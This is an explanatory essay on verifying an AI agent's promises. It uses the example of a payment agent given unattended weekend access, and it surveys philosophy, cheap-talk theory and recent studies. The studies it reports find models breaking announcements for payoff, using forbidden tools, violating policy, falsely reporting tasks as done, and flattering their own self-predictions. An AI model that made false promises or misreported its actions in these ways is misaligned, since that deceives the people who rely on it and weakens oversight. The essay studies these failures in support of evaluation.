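# Verifying an AI's Stated Intentions by Acting on Them

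## What it would mean to verify a stated intention

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software. It can read files, send messages or move money, and it can also state what it is going to do next week. Before people who deploy an agent rely on such a statement, they need a way to tell whether the agent will do what it said, just as employers and lenders do with people.

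Suppose an agent that has been sorting a company's invoices asks for unattended access to the payment system from Friday evening until Monday morning, while the accounts office is closed. It says that it will pay only approved invoices. The company gains $2,000 if the agent keeps its word and loses $38,000 if it doesn't. These figures are illustrative, but the possible loss is often much larger than the gain. Since the loss here is nineteen times the gain, granting access is a good bet only if the agent is more than 95% likely to keep its word.

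A *stated intention* is what an AI system says it will do in a later situation. It becomes a *promise* when the system offers it for someone to rely on, as the agent does here. This usage follows the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains that, in her view, a promise invites the other party to expect the act and plan around it. Most philosophers add that a promise creates a moral obligation. The company needs to know what will happen to its money, whether or not an AI system can have obligations.

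*Verification in advance* means establishing that the agent will keep its promise before anyone depends on it. A *trial* means acting on the promise with something at stake and observing whether the agent keeps it. For example, the company opens the payment system on Friday and checks the ledger on Monday. In a *staged test*, the company sets up a situation where the agent's action has no real consequence, such as a copy of the payment system with invented invoices and no link to the bank. An agent is *faithful* if it would keep the promise in the situation that matters, and *unfaithful* if it would not, whatever the reason.

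### Why nobody can look the answer up

A clerk can check the register to see whether an invoice has been approved, but cannot use it on Friday to check Sunday's payments, because they have not happened yet.

The promised actions will also happen in conditions that do not exist yet. Some of the invoices have not arrived, and one may have a forged approval. A supplier may write on Saturday night that deliveries will stop unless the company pays at once. The agent's promise covers every such case, including those nobody at the company has thought of.

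What the agent does in each case depends on its state, which consists of the numerical parameters the model learned in training, the instructions it runs under, and the text in its working memory. The company can see what this state has produced so far, but it cannot directly see how the same state would respond to an invoice that nobody has written yet. A faithful agent and an unfaithful one may have identical logs up to Friday evening.

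"I will pay only approved invoices" looks like a forecast, but the agent offers it as an intention, and the two need different support. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, distinguished them by the justification, if any, that the speaker gives. The University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* uses the example "I am going to fail this exam". A student who says this after looking at the syllabus is forecasting from evidence, while one who says it because he means to hand in a blank page is expressing an intention, and if asked why, he will give a reason for doing it. The agent may also have an excellent reason, such as that unapproved payments would harm the company. But the company needs the sentence to be true as a forecast, and a good reason for doing something is weak evidence that it will get done.

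### How a promise fails

According to Anscombe, a statement of intention can be false because the speaker is lying or because the speaker does not carry out the intention. For an AI agent, the second case covers several quite different situations.

The agent might lie. In that case, its state on Friday already leads to unapproved payments, and it makes the promise because the promise gets it access. The word "lie" needs care here. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier researchers defined lying in language models without reference to an intention to deceive, because they thought intention had no clear definition for such models.

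The agent might instead misjudge itself. It isn't trying to deceive anyone, and its statement matches how it expects to behave. But that expectation is wrong, and the agent pays when the supplier's threatening message arrives.

An AI might also lack the means to do what it says it will. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) study promises that an agent's tools and runtime give it no way to keep, such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it. They gave four fairly small open-weight models 293 requests that could prompt such promises. The study counted a response as a failure if it made an empty promise, falsely reported that the thing was already done, or made a feasible promise without the tool call needed to keep it. When the models had no tools and no information about their own runtime, 45.9% of their responses failed.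 GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in only 4.4%, but it also graded the responses, including its own.

Unlike the other failures, this one can be caught beforehand, because it depends on how the agent is configured when it states its intention. If the approvals register goes offline when the office shuts, the agent can't tell an approved invoice from any other, and the company can find that out on Friday. Finding that the agent has the means to act proves much less. All five models that Tang and colleagues examined sometimes had the right tool, made the promise, and never called it.

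An agent can also change its mind. On Friday it really is disposed to pay only approved invoices, but something it reads over the weekend changes that by Sunday. This agent would have passed if the company had frozen it on Friday, whereas an agent that misjudges itself was unfaithful all along. Tang and colleagues cite recent studies of agents that accept an instruction about how to proceed and break it in the same turn, fail to act on delayed intentions, or break promises when they benefit from doing so.

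Finally, the system that made the promise may not be the one that has to keep it. The developer might update the model on Saturday, or the company's software might start a new instance that has no record of Friday's conversation. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity bound to a thread of conversation and its memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. On that view, a new instance never promised anything. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, doubts that threads are so unified. He notes that some versions of GPT-5 already sent individual messages within one conversation to different internal models. He also expects that a reply would stay coherent even if two unrelated models took turns writing it, though he has not tested this.

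The company has to know which model version will hold the access on Sunday, and with what instructions and memory, because a promise from any other combination is evidence about a different system. It can establish this without settling the metaphysics.

All of these failures can look the same in the ledger on Monday, but they call for different precautions. A perfect lie detector would not catch an agent that sincerely misjudges itself, and neither the detector nor accurate self-knowledge would help if an update replaced the agent on Saturday.

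### What "intention" has to mean here

For the company's purposes, an intention can be a disposition to act in a certain way. In the payment example, the agent is disposed not to pay an unapproved invoice under the weekend's conditions. A system can have such a disposition without being conscious, and the example does not depend on whether the agent is conscious.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention distinguishes intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. A promise concerns intention for the future. Ward and colleagues define the intention with which someone acts in a way that researchers can test on behaviour. Informally, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would become just as good for it once guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, if Alice would no longer want to water her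 plants once they were certain to grow anyway, then she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

Under this definition, an agent that leaves an unapproved invoice unpaid did so in order to pass Monday's review if it would have found paying just as good when guaranteed to pass either way. If the guarantee would have made no difference, it had another reason, perhaps protecting the company's money. The agent acts the same in both cases, but the two reasons lead to different forecasts for a weekend that no one will review. Ward and colleagues say explicitly that their notion is distinct from intention for the future, and that ascribing intent to AI systems at all is contentious, so their definition does not make a promise measurable. It does show how the reason behind good conduct can matter to a forecast without anyone asking what the agent feels.

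Some philosophers use "intention" in a more demanding sense. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, gives the intention to keep a promise as an example of what language models lack. A person who intends to keep a promise understands the future act as something she has committed herself to, and can recognise afterwards whether she succeeded or failed. On his account, a model's words, like a thermometer's reading, have meaning only because people interpret them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or the forms of agency that people ascribe to them.

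On the other side, *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) builds on Daniel Dennett's proposal that a system counts as an intentional agent if treating it as one explains its behaviour well. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein) approaches the question through internal representations and dispositions to act. Chalmers takes a middle position. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to any system whose behaviour can be interpreted as if it had beliefs and desires, without claiming that it really has them. He concedes that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has these quasi-states.

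A company deciding about invoices mostly doesn't need to settle this dispute, because an agent with no commitments in Keshet's sense could still pay only approved invoices every weekend for years. But if the agent's "I will" expresses no commitment, the link between those words and its conduct on Sunday is only as reliable as the patterns that produced both. Congdon observes that a single prompt telling a model to play a villain can invert its quasi-beliefs at once. The company therefore has to ask what the agent is disposed to do under the weekend's inputs, which nobody has yet.

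### Reliance and trust

To rely on someone is, roughly, to make plans that suppose they will do a certain thing. *An Overview of Trust and Some Key Epistemological Applications* (Dormandy, 2020) takes this definition from earlier work, along with the stock example of Kant's neighbours, who allegedly set their clocks by his daily walk. They relied on Kant to walk but did not trust him to, and they would have had no cause to feel betrayed if he had overslept.

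Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Annette Baier says that people who trust someone count on that person's goodwill, while Katherine Hawley says that the trusted person must have made a commitment. Karen Jones holds that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". Philosophers also disagree about whose commitment a chatbot's promise would be. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues against the usual practice of attributing it to the chatbot's owners.

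The company is deciding whether to rely on the agent. If it grants access, it will plan the weekend on the assumption that the agent will pay only approved invoices, so it needs to judge how probable that is. The agent's motives matter to this decision only insofar as they bear on that probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* discusses an employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. Many philosophers would deny that he is trustworthy, though his conduct is predictable. An agent with similar motives would suit the company for as long as the sanction stayed in force.

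According to the literature on trust, someone who trusts a colleague to drive straight home but then follows him the whole way has stopped trusting him. Similarly, a company that has an accountant confirm each payment over the weekend is not relying on the agent's promise, and it learns only how the agent behaves under that check.

### Odds and the likelihood ratio

Evidence about the agent will nearly always be partial, so it helps to track it numerically. The *odds* that the agent is faithful are the probability that it is faithful divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 80% gives odds of 4 to 1, and the 95% that the company needs gives odds of 19 to 1.

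The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is how much more probable that observation is if the agent is faithful than if it is unfaithful. It multiplies the odds:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation if faithful ÷ probability if unfaithful)

Suppose the company starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the agent is faithful, and runs a staged test on Friday afternoon with one unapproved invoice in the pile. The agent declines to pay the invoice and reports it to the accounts office. If 90% of faithful agents and 30% of unfaithful ones would do this, the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds rise to 12 to 1, and the probability that the agent is faithful rises to about 92%, which is encouraging but still less than the decision requires. If the agent had paid the invoice or failed to report it, the ratio would have been 10% over 70%, or one seventh, and the probability would have dropped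 to about 36%.

An observation that is equally likely from faithful and unfaithful agents has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged, however reassuring it feels. A promise would be such an observation if it were pure cheap talk, meaning a statement that is free to make and doesn't bind the speaker, and if unfaithful agents made it as readily as faithful ones. The 30% is also much harder to estimate than the other figure, because it describes agents whose unfaithfulness nobody has noticed yet. A second test changes the odds further only if it adds evidence that the first didn't provide. If the unfaithful agents that passed once would all pass again on a nearly identical invoice, repeating the test ten times gives the company almost no new evidence.

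### The "only route" argument

One response to these difficulties is that the company can find out only by granting the access and seeing what happens. The argument works by elimination.

1. The agent's word does not settle whether it will keep the promise, because an unfaithful agent can say the same thing.
2. The agent's knowledge of itself does not settle it, because a sincere agent can be wrong about what it will do.
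3. Inspection of the system does not settle it, because nobody can read off from the agent's present state what it will do in conditions that do not yet hold.
4. Incentives do not settle it, because a reward or penalty works only on an agent that responds to it, and whether this agent responds is part of what the company does not know.
5. Apart from these, the only thing left is to act on the promise and observe the result.
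6. So acting on the promise and observing the result is the only way to know whether the agent will keep it.

The first four premises are independent of one another, and each concerns a different source of evidence. The fifth is that the list is complete. "Settle" can mean that a source of evidence makes the matter certain, or merely that it moves the odds past the point where the decision changes, which for the company is 19 to 1. The conclusion can be read strictly, as covering only trials, in which real money is at risk, or loosely, as including staged tests too, since in those someone also gives the agent an invoice and watches what it does.

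## What the AI's word is worth as evidence

The easiest evidence for the company to get on Friday is the agent's promise. Suppose the company already thinks the agent is 90% likely to be faithful, based on everything else it knows, and asks the agent to confirm that it will pay only approved invoices. Nearly any agent would say yes. If 99% of faithful agents and 95% of unfaithful ones would, the likelihood ratio is 99/95, or about 1.04. A yes then raises the odds that the agent is faithful from 9 to 1 to about 9.4 to 1, and the probability from 90% to about 90.4%.

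To break even, the company needs a 95% chance of gaining $2,000 from granting access, against a 5% chance of losing $38,000. With a 90% chance of the gain, granting access costs it $2,000 on average. The AI's promise lowers that average cost to about $1,850, which isn't enough to change the decision.

The company would learn much more from a refusal. On the same figures, 1% of faithful agents and 5% of unfaithful ones would decline to promise. A faithful agent is therefore one fifth as likely to refuse, and a refusal lowers the probability that the agent is faithful to about 64%. Asking once is worthwhile in case the agent declines.

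For the promise alone to raise the company's confidence that the agent is faithful from 90% to the break-even point of 95%, the likelihood ratio would have to be at least 19/9, or about 2.1. Even if every faithful agent made the promise, no more than about 47% of unfaithful agents could make it. But an unfaithful agent loses nothing by promising and gains access, so more than half of them would need some other reason not to promise.

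### When costless talk informs

Economists have studied when cheap talk, meaning talk that has no direct effect on payoffs, can inform a listener. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that it still affects payoffs indirectly, because the listener acts on it. They reject both the view that such talk is never credible and the view that it generally leads people to efficient outcomes.

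Their main example is a firm, Rayco, that wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs. The demanding job suits someone of high ability and the undemanding job suits someone of low ability, but only Sally knows her ability. Suppose first that she would be bored in a job below her ability and overwhelmed in a job above it. She then wants Rayco to know her true ability, so she tells the truth, and Rayco can believe her without any other evidence.

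Now suppose that the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. A low-ability Sally will also say that her ability is high, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Rayco considers high and low ability equally likely, and its payoffs make the undemanding job the safer choice, so it gives her that job. A high-ability Sally misses out on the better-paid job because a low-ability Sally would say anything she could say. A faithful payment agent has the same problem. If the company stays at 90.4% and refuses access, it forgoes the $2,000 that this agent would have earned for it.

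The payment agent is like the second Sally if it wants access regardless of what it will do with it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list this as a case where no equilibrium is informative, since the speaker always wants the same action from the listener. An AI agent might also have no preference about getting access. It then has no motive either to lie or to tell the truth, and it may say "yes, of course" simply because training made that its usual answer to such requests.

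Between these extremes, talk can be partly informative. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's will report only a range in which the truth lies, and that the talk becomes more informative as their interests become more similar.

A small version of the model shows why. Suppose the agent knows how large a payment limit it can handle safely, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the company considers every value equally likely. The company wants to set the limit at that value, but the agent wants it 0.1 higher and dislikes a miss equally in either direction. Exact reports don't work, because the agent would add 0.1 and the company would learn to subtract it. But suppose the agent says only "low" for values below 0.3 and "high" for values above. The company then sets the limit at the average of the range,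 which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the true value is 0.3, the agent wants a limit of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by switching words. At any other value, it prefers the limit it gets by reporting honestly.

If the agent wants a limit higher by *b*, the dividing line is at ½ − 2*b*. When exaggerating carries no penalty, a limited temptation to do so makes the agent's report vaguer. When *b* reaches 0.25, the line is at zero, "low" no longer covers anything, and the report is worthless.

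Announcements of intentions can also help when interests overlap. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, modelled firms considering entering a market with room for only one. Talking beforehand helps them avoid all entering at once, but it can't coordinate them completely if their interests conflict even slightly.

On Friday, the company can give a good deal of weight to the agent's statement that the bank login expires on Saturday. Even an agent that plans to pay one unapproved invoice wants the approved ones to go out, so it has good reason to mention the deadline. The company should give much less weight to the agent's promise, even though the agent made both statements in the same conversation.

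In game theory, the company can also rationally ignore everything the agent says. If talk has no direct effect on payoffs and the listener ignores it, the speaker has no reason to make it informative, so the listener is right to ignore it. Farrell and Rabin think that people who share a language rarely behave this way, and that listeners instead start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask questions like "Why would she want me to think that?" For the payment agent, one obvious answer is that being believed gets it the access, which is true whether or not the agent is faithful.

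### What models do after a promise

Researchers have begun to measure how language models behave when their promises aren't binding and they can gain by breaking them. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in April, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on six single-round games. In one game, fishermen share a lake and each catches between zero and five fish. If they catch more than three each on average, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing.

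Shi and colleagues told the model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked it to choose its actual action in private. Each group had three to five players, only one of which was a model. For each possible combination of announcements, they asked the model five times and recorded its most common answer.

The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They departed 72.9% of the time when doing so could raise their own payoff without hurting the group, compared with 38.4% when the gain came at the group's expense.

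GPT-5.1 graded the models' reasoning in 20,428 cases where they broke an announcement. In about half, the reasoning never mentioned the announcement. In about 16%, the model described the departure as something like lying or defecting, or reasoned strategically about it. The share that never mentioned the announcement ranged from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the usual failure looks more like pursuing payoffs without reflection than deliberate deception. That is plausible, but the written reasoning may be incomplete. The models were prompted only for "brief reasoning", some developers filter the reasoning they release, and a model may take account of an announcement without writing about it. In one of the study's examples, the model reasons that it should keep to the zero fish it announced, but its recorded action is five.

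The main weakness of the study is that Shi and colleagues assigned the models' announcements instead of letting the models choose them. They did this so that every model would face the same temptations, and they argue that a model that breaks an assigned commitment would probably break its own as well. But some of the assigned announcements are ones no sensible player would make. In the example they work through in full, they tell the model that it announced two fish and that the other two players announced four each. If everyone keeps to this, the total is ten, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. A model that catches one fish instead saves the lake for all three players, but Shi and colleagues still count it as lying.

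The assigned announcements cover every option equally, so an agent that ignored its announcement and always made the same choice would break half of them in the three games with two options and five sixths in the three games with six. That averages 66.7%, exactly GPT-5-mini's rate. The overall rate of 56.6% is not far below that, so it may mostly reflect models treating a sentence they hadn't written as irrelevant. The prompt had also told them that their goal was to maximise their final payout.

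A low rate of broken announcements doesn't necessarily mean a model is honest, either. Qwen3-30B broke the fewest announcements, but it also had the largest number of mutually beneficial departures that it did not use, especially in a game where finding the best one takes some arithmetic. It may have kept its word partly because it didn't notice the benefits of breaking it.

### When models choose their own announcements

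A follow-up in July removed the main weakness. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, put five agents into each group and had them play the same six games for ten rounds. In every round each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement of its own choosing, heard the other announcements, and then acted. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how far it trusted each of them. When all five agents ran on the same model, the rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game:

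| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

In Weakest Link, the lowest effort among the five agents sets everyone's reward, so they all do best if they all choose the maximum. Cheap talk theory predicts honest announcements when interests overlap in this way, and Claude kept all 1,000 of its announcements. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, one agent has to give up a small gain or everyone takes a large loss, and each would prefer that another agent did it. Claude broke most of its announcements in that game. The company therefore can't assume that a model that was honest in one situation will be honest in another where the incentives differ.

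The Diner's Dilemma shows most clearly why a promise can be worthless as evidence. Five diners split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish, although all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. In the first round, all 100 Claude agents broke their announcements, and the payoffs show that they all ordered the expensive dish, so they must all have announced the cheap one. Of the agents that were going to order the expensive dish, then, 100% promised not to, which is close to a direct measurement of the figure that the company could only guess at. With a share that high, a promise could not have raised the odds that an agent would order the cheap dish.

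Across all the groups that ran on a single model, about 79% of broken announcements followed a private plan that already differed from the announcement. The share was above 95% for GPT-5.2 and Llama in the Diner's Dilemma, but only 4.5% for GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where it mostly changed course after hearing the others. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces the action. Their prompts also showed each agent its own plan again before it acted, which may have encouraged the agent to follow it.

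Repeating the games lowered some rates and raised others. Claude's rate in the Diner's Dilemma dropped from 100% in the first round to 6% in the second, then stayed between 12% and 28%. In Public Goods, where players choose how much to put into a shared pool, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 97% to 5% over the ten rounds and Claude's from 100% to 8%. But GPT-5.2 became less reliable in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where its rate rose from 10% to 33%. Llama's rate stayed between 95% and 100% in El Farol Bar, where going out is fun only if fewer than half of the group go. The reputation agents build over repeated dealings can evidently matter, but it did not in every case within ten rounds.

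Claude's announcements improved because the agents mostly began to say they would order the expensive dish, not because they treated the other diners better. Its payoffs stayed at the level that results when everyone orders that dish, but the announcements became more useful to a listener. The company would benefit from a similar change, since an agent that admits on Friday that it will pay an urgent invoice without approval could save it $38,000.

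Some breaches were cooperative. Llama broke 98.4% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and its groups earned an average of 2.99 per agent per round. The GPT-5.2 groups broke their word almost as often, but by ordering the expensive dish, and averaged 2.00. A listener who only counted breaches would rate the two models as about equally bad partners.

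An announcement is evidence only if it varies with what the agent is going to do. An agent that always says it will order the cheap option, and always does, never breaks its word, but someone who already knows what it orders learns nothing from the announcement. The rate of broken announcements therefore does not measure how informative an announcement is.

Believing announcements can also lower an agent's payoff. When Shi and colleagues put one Llama agent in a Diner's Dilemma group with four Claude agents, Llama earned an average of 0.02 per round and the Claude agents earned 2.62. The researchers suggest that Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments while Claude treated them as cheap talk. But the effect depends on the mix of models, as two Llama agents in a group with three GPT-5.2 agents did better than the GPT-5.2 agents.

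Shi and colleagues say that their rates should not be cited as estimates of deception in deployed systems. Their agents were also told to maximise a payoff, whereas the company will have told its agent to follow the approvals register, so the rates don't transfer to the payment system. But in the Diner's Dilemma, a model's announcement did not stop it from doing the opposite when its instructions made the opposite attractive. This could matter if the payment agent's other instructions include, say, keeping suppliers happy.

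### Why people's promises carry more weight

Farrell and Rabin remark that people don't seem to lie to or doubt each other as much as game theory predicts. They cite a 1995 bargaining experiment in which people who could talk to each other gained more from trade than the theoretical maximum for purely self-interested bargainers. They take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when they have an incentive to lie.

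Later experiments focused on promises. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had one player decide whether to trust another, who could then privately act at the first player's expense. Players who made promises beforehand tended to behave more trustworthily, although nothing enforced the promises. Charness and Dufwenberg attributed this to guilt, because people don't want to disappoint expectations they have raised. Vanberg (2008) tested this explanation by switching some of the partners after the messages, so that some players faced a person who had received a promise from somebody else. They were less inclined to honour that promise than one of their own, even though the new partner expected just as much. This suggests that people care about keeping their own word, over and above what the other person expects.

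So a human promise can change the odds in a way the company's calculation left out. It is evidence of what the speaker was already going to do, but it can also change what the speaker does. Suppose ten agents out of a hundred would pay an unapproved invoice if nobody had asked them for a promise. If promising stopped five of those ten, the share of faithful agents would rise from 90% to 95%, the company's break-even point, even if all hundred had given the same answer.

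Vanberg's result is also a reason not to read too much into the first study by Shi and colleagues. An announcement that a researcher wrote into the prompt resembles a promise that somebody else made, and people, too, keep those less often than their own.

The follow-up offers a rough check on whether announcing an action makes a model more likely to take it. In some rounds, an agent planned one action but announced another. In groups where every agent ran on the same model, agents took the announced action in only about a tenth of those rounds. Even that may overstate the announcement's effect, since agents heard the others' announcements before acting and may have switched for that reason. A cleaner experiment would have only some agents make a promise, then compare how the two groups act in the same game.

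### Whether honesty training can make promises credible

An AI agent doesn't by default share people's reluctance to break their word, but a developer might train something that works the same way. Economists can model this reluctance as a cost of lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that most theoretical work either assumes that speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, or follows the cheap talk approach of Sobel and Crawford. A model with a lying cost falls between these two approaches, since the speaker can say something false but loses something by doing so. The loss might be guilt for a person and, for an AI agent, a trained disposition against false statements that is strong enough to outweigh some of what it could gain by making one.

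Such training could help the company by making unfaithful agents less willing to promise. If only 20% of them still promised, compared with 99% of faithful agents, a promise would raise the company's confidence that an agent is faithful from 90% to about 98%, and granting access would be worth the risk. Training could also make agents more likely to keep their promises, as seems to happen with people, which would directly increase the share of faithful agents.

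But a disposition to be honest that has a fixed strength will fail once the temptation is large enough. Claude Opus 4.6 was perfectly honest in one game and broke most of its announcements in another, so whatever keeps it honest does not work equally well under all incentives. It would be a mistake to measure an agent's honesty where a lie gains it little and then assume it will be as honest when it has open access to the bank for a weekend.

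Training could also leave the likelihood ratio unchanged or make it worse. If the people or programs that grade an agent's answers reward it for sounding dependable, faithful and unfaithful agents will both learn to promise more readily, and the 95% will move towards 99%. To penalise a false promise, the developer has to let the model act and then compare what it did with what it said. Rewarding accurate answers to factual questions does not involve this comparison, so an agent could become very truthful about invoices without becoming more truthful about itself.

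The two studies by Shi and colleagues can't show how much honesty training helps. Their models differ in size, developer and many aspects of training, so nobody can attribute the gap between 29.4% and 68.2%, for example, to honesty training. A direct measurement would compare two versions of one model that differ only in that training. Researchers would put agents running each version in situations where they would gain by breaking a promise, then count how many of the agents that did what the promise ruled out had declined to make it. The company would need that count for an agent like its own, with similar stakes, before it replaced the 95% with a lower figure.

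Even then, a penalty for lying deters only statements that the agent expects to be false, so it doesn't help when an agent sincerely misjudges itself.

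## Whether an AI can predict its own behaviour

An unfaithful agent that sincerely misjudges itself is as likely to promise as a faithful one. This undermines the earlier example, in which honesty training cut the share of unfaithful agents that promise to 20%. If half of the unfaithful agents sincerely misjudge themselves, those agents promise 99% of the time and the others 20% of the time, which averages about 60%. A promise then raises the company's confidence to about 94% instead of 98%, and granting access is a bad bet again. The same happens whenever more than about a third of unfaithful agents sincerely misjudge themselves.

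### Testing for self-knowledge

A model can describe itself accurately without any knowledge specific to itself. Someone who says he gets irritable when hungry is probably right, but a stranger could have guessed it. To test a model's self-knowledge, researchers therefore measure how often it does something under varied conditions, ask it to predict those rates, and check whether its answers are more accurate than predictions made without self-knowledge.

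Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran this test on nine behavioural evaluations. These measured, among other things, how often a model lies under pressure, uses a forbidden tool, gives up a correct answer when a user objects, or breaks an airline's booking policy for an insistent customer. They tested six small to mid-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), running each frontier model with reasoning on and off, for a total of twelve entries.

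In the evaluation on giving up correct answers, each condition was an exam subject, such as law or chemistry. The researchers counted how often the model abandoned a right answer in each subject. Then they described the situation and asked how many times out of 100 the model would do so. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

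The average correlation for plain self-report was 0.04, so the models' answers accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation in their behaviour (0.04 squared). Someone who used those answers to guess which of two situations had the higher rate would be right about 51% of the time. The last column of the table gives this percentage for the other methods. The percentages are only a rough guide because they rest on the assumption that predicted and measured rates follow a joint bell curve.

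| Who predicts, and about whom | Information given | Correlation | Correct guesses between two situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description | 0.04 | 51% |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description | 0.16 | 55% |
| The model, about itself | Its record in other conditions | 0.19 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same record | 0.28 | 59% |
| The model, about itself | The exact test items | 0.24 | 58% |
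| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test items | 0.28 | 59% |
| Other models, each about itself | The exact test items | 0.35 | 61% |
| No one (average measured behaviour of other models) | None | 0.53 | 68% |

Seeing the exact items helped the models just as much when the question was about "capable AI agents in general" as when it was about themselves. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. The models could evidently work out something about how AI agents behave, but asking them about themselves added nothing.

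Other models' answers about themselves did even better, at 0.35, though part of that lead may come from averaging, since the mean of many guesses tends to be more accurate than a single guess. In a fairer comparison that took each model's answers separately, the answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models. A model's answers about itself therefore described other models almost equally well.

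Frontier models did not do clearly better than the smaller models at reporting on themselves. The estimated improvement was 0.02, with an uncertainty range of −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest gain is possible.

### How much there was to know

A low score can also mean that the measurements were too noisy for anyone to predict. If a model gives up 4 right answers on 20 law questions, it might give up 6 on another 20. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling for each model and evaluation, which is the correlation a perfect predictor would reach given this sampling error. They dropped cases where the noise was too large or the model always behaved the same way. In the remaining cases, the models' predictions based on the exact items typically reached 27% of the ceiling, while predictions based on the average behaviour of other models reached 69%.

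There may also have been little to know about any particular model. Models mostly find the same exam subjects hard, so only about 4% of the reliable variation in exam accuracy was specific to one model. On the evaluations of agents following a policy, the figure was as high as 97%. The model-specific share is an upper limit on what self-knowledge could explain, because no model may be able to report some of that variation. But a failure to predict is much stronger evidence against self-knowledge where this share is high.

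The airline evaluation is the most similar of the nine to the payment job. The agent has a policy of about 1,300 words and working tools for changing reservations, and a simulated customer keeps demanding something that the policy forbids. Nothing in the software blocks the change. The correlation with actual violations was 0.01 for self-reports and 0.11 for predictions from the exact items. These figures are uncertain because each model faced only seven such conditions and the items included only the opening of a long conversation. Other models' behaviour did not predict violations either, with a correlation of −0.09.

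Before scoring the final test data, Blandfort and Pawar wrote down thirteen expected outcomes. Nine held, one partly held and three failed. In earlier data, models had seemed to predict their own behaviour somewhat better than others did on two evaluations. One of the failed predictions concerned this advantage, which did not reappear in the final data.

### The flattering bias

Models mostly made more favourable predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate meant bad behaviour, models given only a description of the evaluation predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for agents in general. When models could see the exact test items, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, asking a model about itself raised its estimate.

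Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it deserves less weight than the ones they planned. A flattering answer can also be the more accurate one. One evaluation measured how often models chose an answer they believed was wrong because it scored higher. The models' estimates for themselves averaged 2 percentage points too low, while their estimates for AI agents in general were 31 percentage points too high.

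The bias seems to come partly from how models interpret the question. In the cases where the two answers differed most, models answered "would you" with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", and answered the question about agents in general with an estimate of frequency. In Anscombe's terms, the payment agent may state an intention even when the company asks it for a forecast.

Describing the misconduct explicitly made the predictions even less informative. When the researchers explained how they would identify answers chosen for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction about its own behaviour fell from 75% to zero. If the company asks on Friday, "How often would you pay an invoice without approval?", its question will use the kind of wording that drew the least informative replies.

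An AI that promises to pay only approved invoices is in effect predicting that it will pay unapproved ones at a rate of zero in every situation. All twelve entries made the same kind of prediction about using a forbidden tool on PropensityBench, an evaluation that puts an agent under increasing pressure to use that tool when a safe one would work equally well. The prediction was true throughout the test data for three entries, GPT-5.5 in both settings and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning. The other nine used the forbidden tool about 42% of the time on average. Since both groups gave the same answer, it had a likelihood ratio of 1. The three clean records may also be misleading, because Blandfort and Pawar could not rule out that those models had recognised a test.

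### Training a model on its own record

An obvious remedy is to train the model further on its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own answers. The records concerned how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when that means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no", a habit that varies a lot between models. All four then predicted this habit better in new categories of question. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour rose from −0.17 to 0.72.

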